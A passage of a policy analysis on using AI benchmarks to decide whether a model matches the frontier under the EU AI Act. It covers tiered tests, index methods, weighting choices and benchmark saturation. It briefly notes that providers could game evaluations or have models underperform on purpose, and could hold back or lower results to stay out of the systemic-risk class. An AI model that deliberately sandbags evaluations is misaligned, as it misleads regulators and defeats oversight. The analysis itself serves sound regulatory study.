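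The tiers could miss a mid-range model with unusual skill at cyberattacks. It could score below the minimum in Tier 1, raise no red flag about manipulation or control, and never reach the cyber tests. This is the kind of model that justifies a second trigger. A low minimum would reduce the problem but send more models to the expensive tests. Vanschoren also recommends classifying models on "a combination of" general capabilities and harmful propensities, which leaves it unclear whether a model needs both or only one.

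He says that cyber benchmarks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which target one narrow behaviour or use model-written questions, which can be unreliable. He adds that there are few common standards, and that providers could game the tests or have their models underperform on purpose.

A bigger difficulty for the legal test is that many safety benchmarks measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. For example, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind leading models on cyber and biology tasks, but that the model refused none of the hazardous tasks it was given. It would therefore rate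 as highly dangerous on a propensity test even though its abilities are behind the frontier. Article 3(64) is about capabilities, so Vanschoren's second trigger fits better with designation, where the Commission can weigh many kinds of evaluation.

The cost of testing matters legally as well as practically. Staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, writing in a personal capacity, have applied the EU principle of proportionality to AI testing. According to Knowledge4Policy's summary, *New paper in Science* (2026), they argue that an evaluation should be informative about a specific risk, and that testers should check whether a less burdensome one would be about as informative. If general benchmarks predicted hazardous ability well, proportionality would count against making every provider pay for specialist tests.

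### What popular benchmarks cover

A regulator who relied on well-known public benchmarks would be comparing general ability, even if they meant to compare hazardous ability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) reviewed the tests that five large developers report and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers then used a language model to label each question with any of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the question tested.

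Most of the labels concerned propensities. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Prandi and colleagues then determined which labels relate to each of the four risks.

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the most direct ability |
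|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN harm | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading human oversight |

Manipulation accounts for about 88% of all the questions, but nearly all of these are about hallucination and bias, so the total overstates how well the benchmarks cover manipulation. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual ones from MMLU, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The last column is a better guide to hazardous ability. The benchmarks also contained no questions on self-replication or on automating AI research.

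Using a model as the judge adds some error. Prandi and colleagues compared three models with human experts on 597 questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most. Its agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. The experts had not given about 22% of the capability labels it assigned, and it missed about 24% of the labels they had given. These averages are weak evidence of its accuracy on the rare labels that matter most here. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a random sample of 597 would include one only about 5% of the time, so the comparison with experts barely tested the judge on that category. Still, only errors on a very large scale would overturn the main finding.

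Prandi and colleagues' choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. They left out coding and mathematics tests, as well as SecureBio, a biology test that their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations. Their result therefore shows that popular general benchmarks contain few hazard questions, but not that nobody tests for hazards or that general scores fail to predict hazardous ability.

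### Do general scores predict hazardous ability?

General and hazardous ability have risen together over several years, and sometimes one training run improves both. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it advertised "emergent" cyber capabilities alongside better coding. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to further training of GLM-5.2's base model. But this long-term correlation is only modestly useful for a parity test, which compares models near the top at one moment, when a few months of progress can decide the result.

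Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a closer check because several organisations have estimated how far they trail the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and has a separate index for cyber, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as did the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached the same overall score as each open-weight model.

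| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
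| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Epoch AI's two figures suggest that open-weight models are two or three months further behind on cyber than overall, but the figures cover different models and dates. CAISI measured both abilities in one model, GLM-5.2, at the same time and found it closer to the frontier on cyber than overall. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

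The overall lag also depends heavily on the choice of general tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which is not a hazardous ability. An overall score can therefore misjudge a model's position on cyber by a few months in either direction, but the evidence does not show that hazardous ability consistently trails general ability. There are no comparable estimates here for manipulation or loss of control, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

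CAISI's individual scores, given as percentages, suggest which general tests are better predictors. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
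| Security challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the closed models on science and mathematics, and slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, but its score on building exploits is well under half of Mythos Preview's. It is also far behind on PortBench, a test of ordinary programming, where the four models rank in the same order as on ExploitBench. That match would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is only weak evidence that the two results are related. A link is plausible, though, because both tests reward long stretches of independent programming. AISI similarly reports that when a model gets stuck in one of its simulated attacks, testers cannot tell whether the model lacks cyber skill or the general ability to keep a long task going.

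### When the two bases disagree

GLM-5.2 would match the frontier if models were compared only on exam questions, but would fall clearly short if they were compared on building exploits. Z.ai would have had little reason to volunteer the second comparison. It published coding results, which it said placed the model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but no cyber results.

If a regulator compares general ability, a strong but fairly harmless model will enter the systemic-risk class, and its provider can argue under Article 52(2) that it poses no systemic risk. A weaker model with one dangerous skill will stay out unless the Commission designates it. Both errors can be corrected, although designation is slow. If a regulator compares only hazardous ability, a leading model could stay out because tests for its dangers do not exist yet. This is a real possibility for loss of control, where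 tests are least developed. Biology tests also have gaps. For example, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

A comparison of hazardous ability would also be relative, which is a poor fit for hazards because a model can drop out of the class when stronger ones appear, even though its own risks are unchanged. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". GLM-5.3, for example, was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber in October 2026, so it would not have counted as a match under a strict cyber comparison. That same month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

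## How can many benchmark scores become one judgment?

Whichever abilities a regulator tests, it has to turn a set of scores into a yes or no. A rule for combining the scores is compensatory if a strong result can make up for a weak one, as in an average. It is non-compensatory if a weak result counts against a model regardless of its other results, as when an exam requires a pass in every subject. Most published methods are largely compensatory, but they differ in how much weakness a strong domain can offset, and this can change the result for a model near the threshold.

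### The method proposed to the Joint Research Centre

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their weighted average for the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities. They suggested six benchmarks and worked through an example with four of them: MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam; GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions; MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics collection; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The method has four steps:

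1. The regulator builds a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The models should range from weak to strong. The example has 33.
2. It standardises each column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by the spread of its scores. This puts tests with different scales on the same footing.
3. It finds the first principal component. Each model is now a point with four coordinates, and the first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this direction runs from models that are weak at everything to models that are strong at everything. A model's position along it then serves as a measure of general capability.
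4. It picks a reference model and draws the line at that model's position.

For the four benchmarks, with scores as fractions of 1, these steps give a formula that any provider can apply to its own results:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L its result on MATH-level-5 and H its result on HumanEval.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference. It scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, so its total is 1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25, or about 0.98. They report 0.99, and the difference comes from rounding the weights. The 5.25 doesn't affect the verdict, because it is subtracted from both the candidate's total and the reference model's.

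Nine of the 33 models reached the line, including GPT-4o itself. Of these, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 3.11, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored lowest apart from GPT-4o, at 1.11. Mistral Large fell just short, at 0.94.

GPT-4o was only an illustrative choice of reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Their table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a total of 2.79. If o1-preview had been the reference model, o3-mini would have been the only other model to match it, so the same data and formula would have produced a group of two models instead of nine.

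### How much a single number captures

The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores. The figure would be closer to 25% if the four tests had nothing in common, so this is good evidence that they share a common factor. The second and third components account for another 18% and 6%.

The jagged profiles are in the 31% that the total leaves out. That share would probably be larger among the leading models alone, because much of the common factor comes from the gap between models that can do most of the tasks and models that can do hardly any. The 33 models range from o3-mini down to versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. A parity dispute would involve models much closer in ability, where differences between domains matter more.

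The four tests have nearly equal weights once standardised: 26% for MMLU-Pro, 25% each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 23% for HumanEval. The weights in the formula look less equal because they apply to raw scores. A point on GPQA-diamond counts about 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval, since the models' GPQA scores were less spread out. Because the standardised weights are so similar, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that takes the plain average of a model's scores. It selects the same nine models on their data and is much easier to explain to a provider or a judge.

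Some of the data cannot be right. The table gives the smallest Llama 2 model 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. A larger Llama 2 model scores zero on three tests and has the same GPQA-diamond score as the smaller one. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks third from the bottom because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

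Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They estimated a small number of missing entries using principal component analysis, which assumes the pattern that the analysis then measures and so tends to make the scores look more one-dimensional than they are. The faulty rows also affect the weights, because they change the spread of each column and the correlations between columns. The method may be sound, but no regulator should adopt these weights.

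### A stable ranking with unstable verdicts

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when they remove benchmarks or models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order and 0 if half the pairs have switched. Removing one benchmark gave values of 0.91 to 0.93, and the lowest value from removing two was 0.80. Removing models changed the ranking less. After they dropped 20 of the 33 models at random and refitted the weights, tau averaged 0.98, and with only three models left it was 0.81. They conclude that the method is "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes".

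That is a fair conclusion about the ranking as a whole. But classification depends on whether a model falls above or below one threshold, and the order of most of the 528 pairs, such as o3-mini and Llama 2, was never in doubt. Based on the scores in the table below, the last column shows which classifications change if a regulator takes the plain average of the three remaining tests and keeps GPT-4o as the reference.

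| Benchmark removed | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch order | Verdicts that change on a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.91 | 23 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini now match |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.93 | 19 | Mistral Large now matches |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.92 | 21 | Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash no longer match |
| HumanEval | 0.93 | 18 | Mistral Large now matches |

Every removal changes at least one verdict. Using the formula's own weights without refitting them produces the same changes, except that Gemini 1.5 Flash narrowly stays in. The first row is the most awkward because GPT-4o-mini is OpenAI's smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o, and few people would call it equal to the full model.

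These removals could easily happen. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by May 2025 HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the leading models, and they recommend dropping such tests at six-monthly reviews. Dropping HumanEval would have brought Mistral Large into the class without any change in the model.

Small changes in weight can also change the result. Mistral Large beats GPT-4o by 8.0 points in mathematics and trails it by 3.8, 2.0 and 3.6 points on the other three tests. With equal weights, its overall score falls just short of GPT-4o's. It would match if mathematics counted for 29% of the total instead of 25%.

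### Minimum scores before the total

The formula doesn't limit how far a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. GPQA-diamond questions have four options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, some 19 points below GPT-4o. It could make up the difference by scoring about 75% on MATH-level-5 and equalling GPT-4o on the other two tests. The model would then count as a match despite having no measurable knowledge of advanced science.

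The tiered version described earlier prevents this by setting minimum scores of 65% on MMLU-Pro in the first step, and 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 in the second.

Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first step and 11 pass the second. GPT-4o-mini fails the first step with 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, though it would meet both later minimums and beats GPT-4o on both of those tests. All nine models that reach GPT-4o's total also meet the minimums, so on this data the filters save a lot of testing without changing any verdict.

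The tiers would change the verdict for a specialized model. A hypothetical model might score 62% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH-level-5 and 92% on HumanEval. The formula gives it 2.17, well above GPT-4o and slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models. The tiered version rejects it at the first step, before the total is calculated, because it falls three points short on MMLU-Pro, the general exam.

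Minimum scores also make it easier for a provider to keep a model out of the class by holding back its performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.6% on MATH-level-5, so a drop of 12 points would be enough to take it below the 45% minimum. Anthropic would have had to lower that score by about 34 points to bring the model's total below GPT-4o's through that test alone, and outsiders would notice a drop that large.

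Whether to set minimums depends on how one reads Article 3(64). On the overall reading, a low minimum is defensible as a check that a model is broadly capable, but a high one brings the test close to the every-domain reading.

### Scales built from incomplete results

The Joint Research Centre method needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Real records have many gaps, because testers retire old benchmarks and rarely run new ones on old models. Item response theory offers a way to compare models despite these gaps. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

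Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI models. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

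Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, which is behind some of the estimates in the previous section. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or 0.97, so the expected score is 72%.

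How much a strong result can offset a weak one depends partly on each test's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so its scores change more slowly with capability. Suppose one model has the ARC-AGI score expected at a capability of 150 (72%) and the WeirdML score expected at 140 (39%), while another has the reverse (25% and 59%). A simple fit that treats the tests as equally noisy puts the first model at about 148 and the second at about 142, because the steeper test has more influence. This weighting is statistically reasonable, since a steep test provides more information about capability near its own difficulty, but it makes a model's rank depend partly on whether its strengths are in domains with steep tests.

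The approach also assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They defend it because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. But its errors differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repairs and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second factor in the scores, a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

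Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own domain. It also publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cyber. These use the same scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the pattern in its title had persisted across most Claude generations, although the mathematics values of the two latest models it covered were within a point of their overall values. A regulator could publish such domain values next to the overall one with little extra work, since they come from the same results.

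The index's ability to work with missing results is also a weakness for legal purposes. It treats a missing result as no evidence, not as a zero, so a provider whose model is poor at biology could raise the model's index value by not publishing biology results. A provider that wanted to stay out of the class could withhold its best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select flattering results, and reduces the problem by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. It also requires at least four benchmark results per model, but they need not come from different domains.

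Another problem is that Epoch AI estimates the models' values and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, so a model's value can move slightly when new results arrive for other models. This is harmless for tracking progress, but much less acceptable if a provider could enter the systemic-risk class because someone else tested an unrelated model. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the difficulties and slopes for a set period. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a similar approach, using difficulties and slopes from the overall index to calculate values for software and mathematics.

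### Weighted averages with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a more familiar kind of index, a weighted average of each model's scores on the same nine tests. Its staff choose the weights. In the version it launched in October, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

In this index, a test's weight limits how much a high score on it can offset low scores elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, with 67%. Because the test counts for 10% of the index, even a perfect score would have raised Kimi's total only from 46 to about 49, well short of Claude Opus 5.5's 58. Kimi therefore matches the frontier on the one-domain reading but not on this average. Six models led at least one of the nine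 tests, so all six would qualify on the one-domain reading.

An average also hides differences between categories. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has an overall score of 26.0. By his calculation, it scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general knowledge, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same overall score.

The October update also shows how much the choice of tests matters. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version and 12 points behind under the new one. A regulator that allowed a shortfall of five points would have counted that model as a match before the update but not after it. The two gaps are not on quite the same scale, because harder tests tend to spread models out, so the regulator would have to adjust its tolerance with every new version to account for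 the difference.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the weights in its index towards tasks that models carry out as agents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, partly to stop developers from gaming the index, and added tests closer to office work. These priorities are sensible for a business choosing a model, but they have no particular connection with systemic risk, and the index has no separate category for cyber.

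Some of the weighting happens inside the tests, where it is easy to miss. GDP.pdf, for example, tests reasoning about long documents. Under the Artificial Analysis rules, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and each task has about 13. If the criteria are independent, a model that meets each one 95% of the time passes about 52% of tasks, while a model that meets each one 98% of the time passes about 77%. This non-compensatory rule turns a three-point gap into a 25-point gap, and the resulting scores enter the average like any others.

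The general knowledge category raises a different legal problem, because Article 3(64) is about capabilities and part of this category arguably measures a propensity. A third of the weight of its largest test depends on how rarely the model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

### Counting wins

A regulator could also ignore the size of the differences and count how often one model beats another. This avoids having to decide how many points on a mathematics test are worth one point on a biology test. But it discards useful information. In the Joint Research Centre data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini win two tests each, so the count is a draw, even though GPT-4o leads by ten points on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4o-mini leads by only half a point on GPQA-diamond.

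Counting wins can also fail to produce a ranking. The scores below are invented.

| Domain | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Coding | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Biology | 85 | 80 | 90 |

Model A beats model B in two of the three domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. If the model that wins more domains in each pairing counts as more advanced, none of the three is the most advanced, although an average would rank them equal. The Act's definition assumes that some models are ahead of others, so a rule that can produce this kind of cycle is a poor basis for it.

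Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the circle by giving each model the one number that best fits its wins and losses. Public leaderboards such as LMArena calculate them from people's votes between two answers. Artificial Analysis uses them for its main test of office work, in which AI judges compare some aspects of the models' work. Like Epoch AI's index, the method assumes that models differ mainly in overall strength. A model's strength in one domain raises its rating in proportion to how often that domain comes up, so if most voters ask about coding, the rating mostly measures coding. Ho and colleagues note that ratings from human votes cost more than an index built from existing benchmark results.

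Elo ratings have no natural maximum, so anyone including them in an average has to choose a conversion. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, which turns a lead of 100 Elo points into 5 points on that test. Dividing by 1,000 instead would turn the same lead into 10 points, doubling the test's effect on the gap between two models.

### Choices that statistics cannot settle

A statistician can say how to standardise the scores and handle missing results, whether two tests measure much the same thing, and how much each choice affects the verdict. The other decisions depend on the law's purpose.

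The first of these is what should determine a test's weight. Principal component analysis gives a high weight to a test whose results rise and fall with those of the other tests. That is a good way to find a common factor, but it doesn't measure importance. If a regulator added a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, and its results did not follow the rest, the method would give it a weight close to zero, even though it might be the test that matters most under the Act. In its indexes for particular professions, Artificial Analysis instead sets the weights by how often each capability comes up in that field's work. Similarly, Hobbhahn and colleagues' simplified version lets the enforcement authority set weights based on its own view of each benchmark's importance.

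The choice of benchmarks also affects how much each skill counts. Three of the six benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest involve programming: HumanEval, a test of repairs to real software, and a test of machine-learning engineering. With equal weights, programming would make up half the total. Principal component analysis might not correct this, because a group of closely related tests has extra influence on the first component. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem in their method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. A regulator can reduce the problem by grouping tests into domains and weighting the domains, but it still has to decide what the domains are.

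Practical criteria for choosing benchmarks can also affect the outcome. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are public, widely accepted and cheap, with a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one person's work. These criteria suit question-and-answer tests, and they propose using only part of the two most expensive benchmarks, in which models work as agents. The criteria are reasonable if providers have to run the tests themselves, but they favour models that do well on question-and-answer tests over models that do well at long, independent work. GLM-5.2's results in the previous section showed that these abilities can be quite different.

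Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority and take no position on whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. They also suggest that an expert group could oversee the choice of benchmarks, and that the authority should update the benchmarks and the line every six months.

That timetable would be hard to fit with the Act's procedure. If the Commission put the benchmarks and weights into a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council would have three months to object to each update, which is half of every cycle. If the delegated act set only the general method and left the benchmarks to experts, updates would be faster, but the experts' choices could move a model in or out of the class without either institution having a chance to object.

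## Can saturated or contaminated benchmarks still separate frontier models from the rest?

Even after a regulator has chosen and weighted its benchmarks, they can become less useful for telling strong models apart. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated for a given model when that model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers. Saturation hides real differences between models, while contamination can hide them or create false ones.

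### How a ceiling shrinks a gap

The Joint Research Centre proposal includes GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, on which models scoring 93% and 95% differ by four questions. Gaps shrink near the top because few questions are left to get right. On the curve that Ho and colleagues fit to benchmark scores, an improvement that raises one model from 50% to 73% would raise a model at 95% only to 98%.

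The top models' scores had become very close by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, led with 95.45%, or nine wrong answers, and the model in 17th place had only six more. Claude Fable 5.1, which led Artificial Analysis' overall index that month, scored 93.43%, behind six other models and level with a much cheaper one from Google. If a regulator allowed a five-point shortfall, 23 models would match the leader.

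How models rank also depends on who runs the test. In the CAISI results given earlier, GLM-5.2 was half a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on these questions, but in Vals AI's results it was almost seven points behind.

GPQA-diamond is saturated, but if the test ran properly, it can still help show that a model is well behind the frontier. GPT-4o scored about 54% in Vals AI's more recent run, and a few lucky questions can't explain the 40-point gap between it and frontier models. A high score, however, is weak evidence that a model has reached the frontier.

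### The one-point rule

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as saturated, and phasing it out, when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, usually 100%. The table applies this rule to five of their six suggested benchmarks. The MMLU-Pro score comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the GPQA-diamond score comes from LLM Reference's *GPQA*. The score for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The other two scores come from the proposal itself.

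| Benchmark | Best score | Date | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.1% | Early 2026 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 96.4% | October 2026 | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | February 2025 | No |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | February 2025 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | February 2026 | No |

The MATH-level-5 and HumanEval scores are old, and newer models may have passed 99%. But testers have already dropped the other three benchmarks, which the rule would have kept in the basket. Artificial Analysis replaced MMLU-Pro and then, in September, GPQA-diamond. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA-diamond on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified.

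The rule is especially strict for short tests. A model that misses two of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions scores 98.99%, just outside the limit, so each of the three best models could miss only one. If the answer key had two errors, models that answered every question correctly would never meet the rule.

Hobbhahn and colleagues say that some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or have wrong answers in the key, though they don't estimate how many. They would let the regulator use a lower "effective ceiling" to account for these questions. Nine faulty questions would lower the ceiling to 95.45%, exactly the leader's score on Vals AI, and the test would count as saturated, but with eight it would not. Because a single question could change the result, the regulator would need a careful audit to defend its decision.

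Under a better rule, a regulator could drop a benchmark once models that clearly differ on newer tests of similar skills score no further apart on it than chance would produce. This rule would have removed GPQA-diamond without requiring agreement on its true ceiling.

### Faulty questions do not give a clean ceiling

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how far below 100% a benchmark's effective ceiling can be. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct repairs because they required details or extra features that the task never mentioned.

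Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. If no model can solve them, the highest possible score is 83.6%, and the best models, at 80.9%, were within three points of it. The one-point rule would not have applied until scores reached 99%.

However, a regulator can't calculate the highest possible score by subtracting the share of faulty problems from 100%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. That would suggest a maximum of 70%, yet models had reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so incomplete repairs pass. Models may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training.

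Removing the faulty tasks and rescoring every model would therefore be safer than lowering the ceiling. But this requires results for each task, which developers' headline scores don't provide. It also requires agreement about which tasks are faulty. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents supervised by humans marked 27.4% of tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 34.1%.

### Equal on one try

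Measuring how consistently models succeed can also separate those that score near the maximum. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, which widened the spread from two points to about 12. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google DeepMind built the test, but none of its models came first.

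Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt widens the gaps between models, and part of that effect is arithmetic. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. The stricter score enlarges existing differences in error rates, but it also enlarges chance error. In one of Kelly and colleagues' comparisons, which covered a wider range of models, all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in several attempts was enough, but their scores ran from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. A regulator that recorded only the best of several attempts would have treated all 12 as about equal.

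The exam itself would be a poor test of whether a model matches the frontier. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This puts those five at a disadvantage against other models. Errors in visual perception also account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the ranking depends heavily on how well a model understands images.

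Measuring consistency across repeated runs is more useful than the exam itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues already ask for the average of three runs of GPQA-diamond, and a regulator could use the same runs to count the questions that a model gets right all three times. It is less clear whether consistency should affect parity, because Article 3(64) refers to capabilities, and a model that succeeds once in four attempts arguably has the capability. One success may be enough for someone who wants a working cyberattack and can check the result. But a model carrying out a long task on its own has to get most of the steps right, so consistency is much closer to being part of the capability in that case.

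### Is a six-month review fast enough?

The six-monthly review that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend may be too infrequent. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that rate, if the best model scored 60% on a test when the regulator adopted it, the top score would reach 100% before the next review. Progress was slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where leading models gained 30 points in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report nevertheless found that tests meant to last for years now become saturated in months.

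Artificial Analysis faced the same problem with its index. It launched a new version in January 2026 and held back some changes to keep the index stable while developers released major models. By September it considered an interim update urgent, and it replaced the index again in October.

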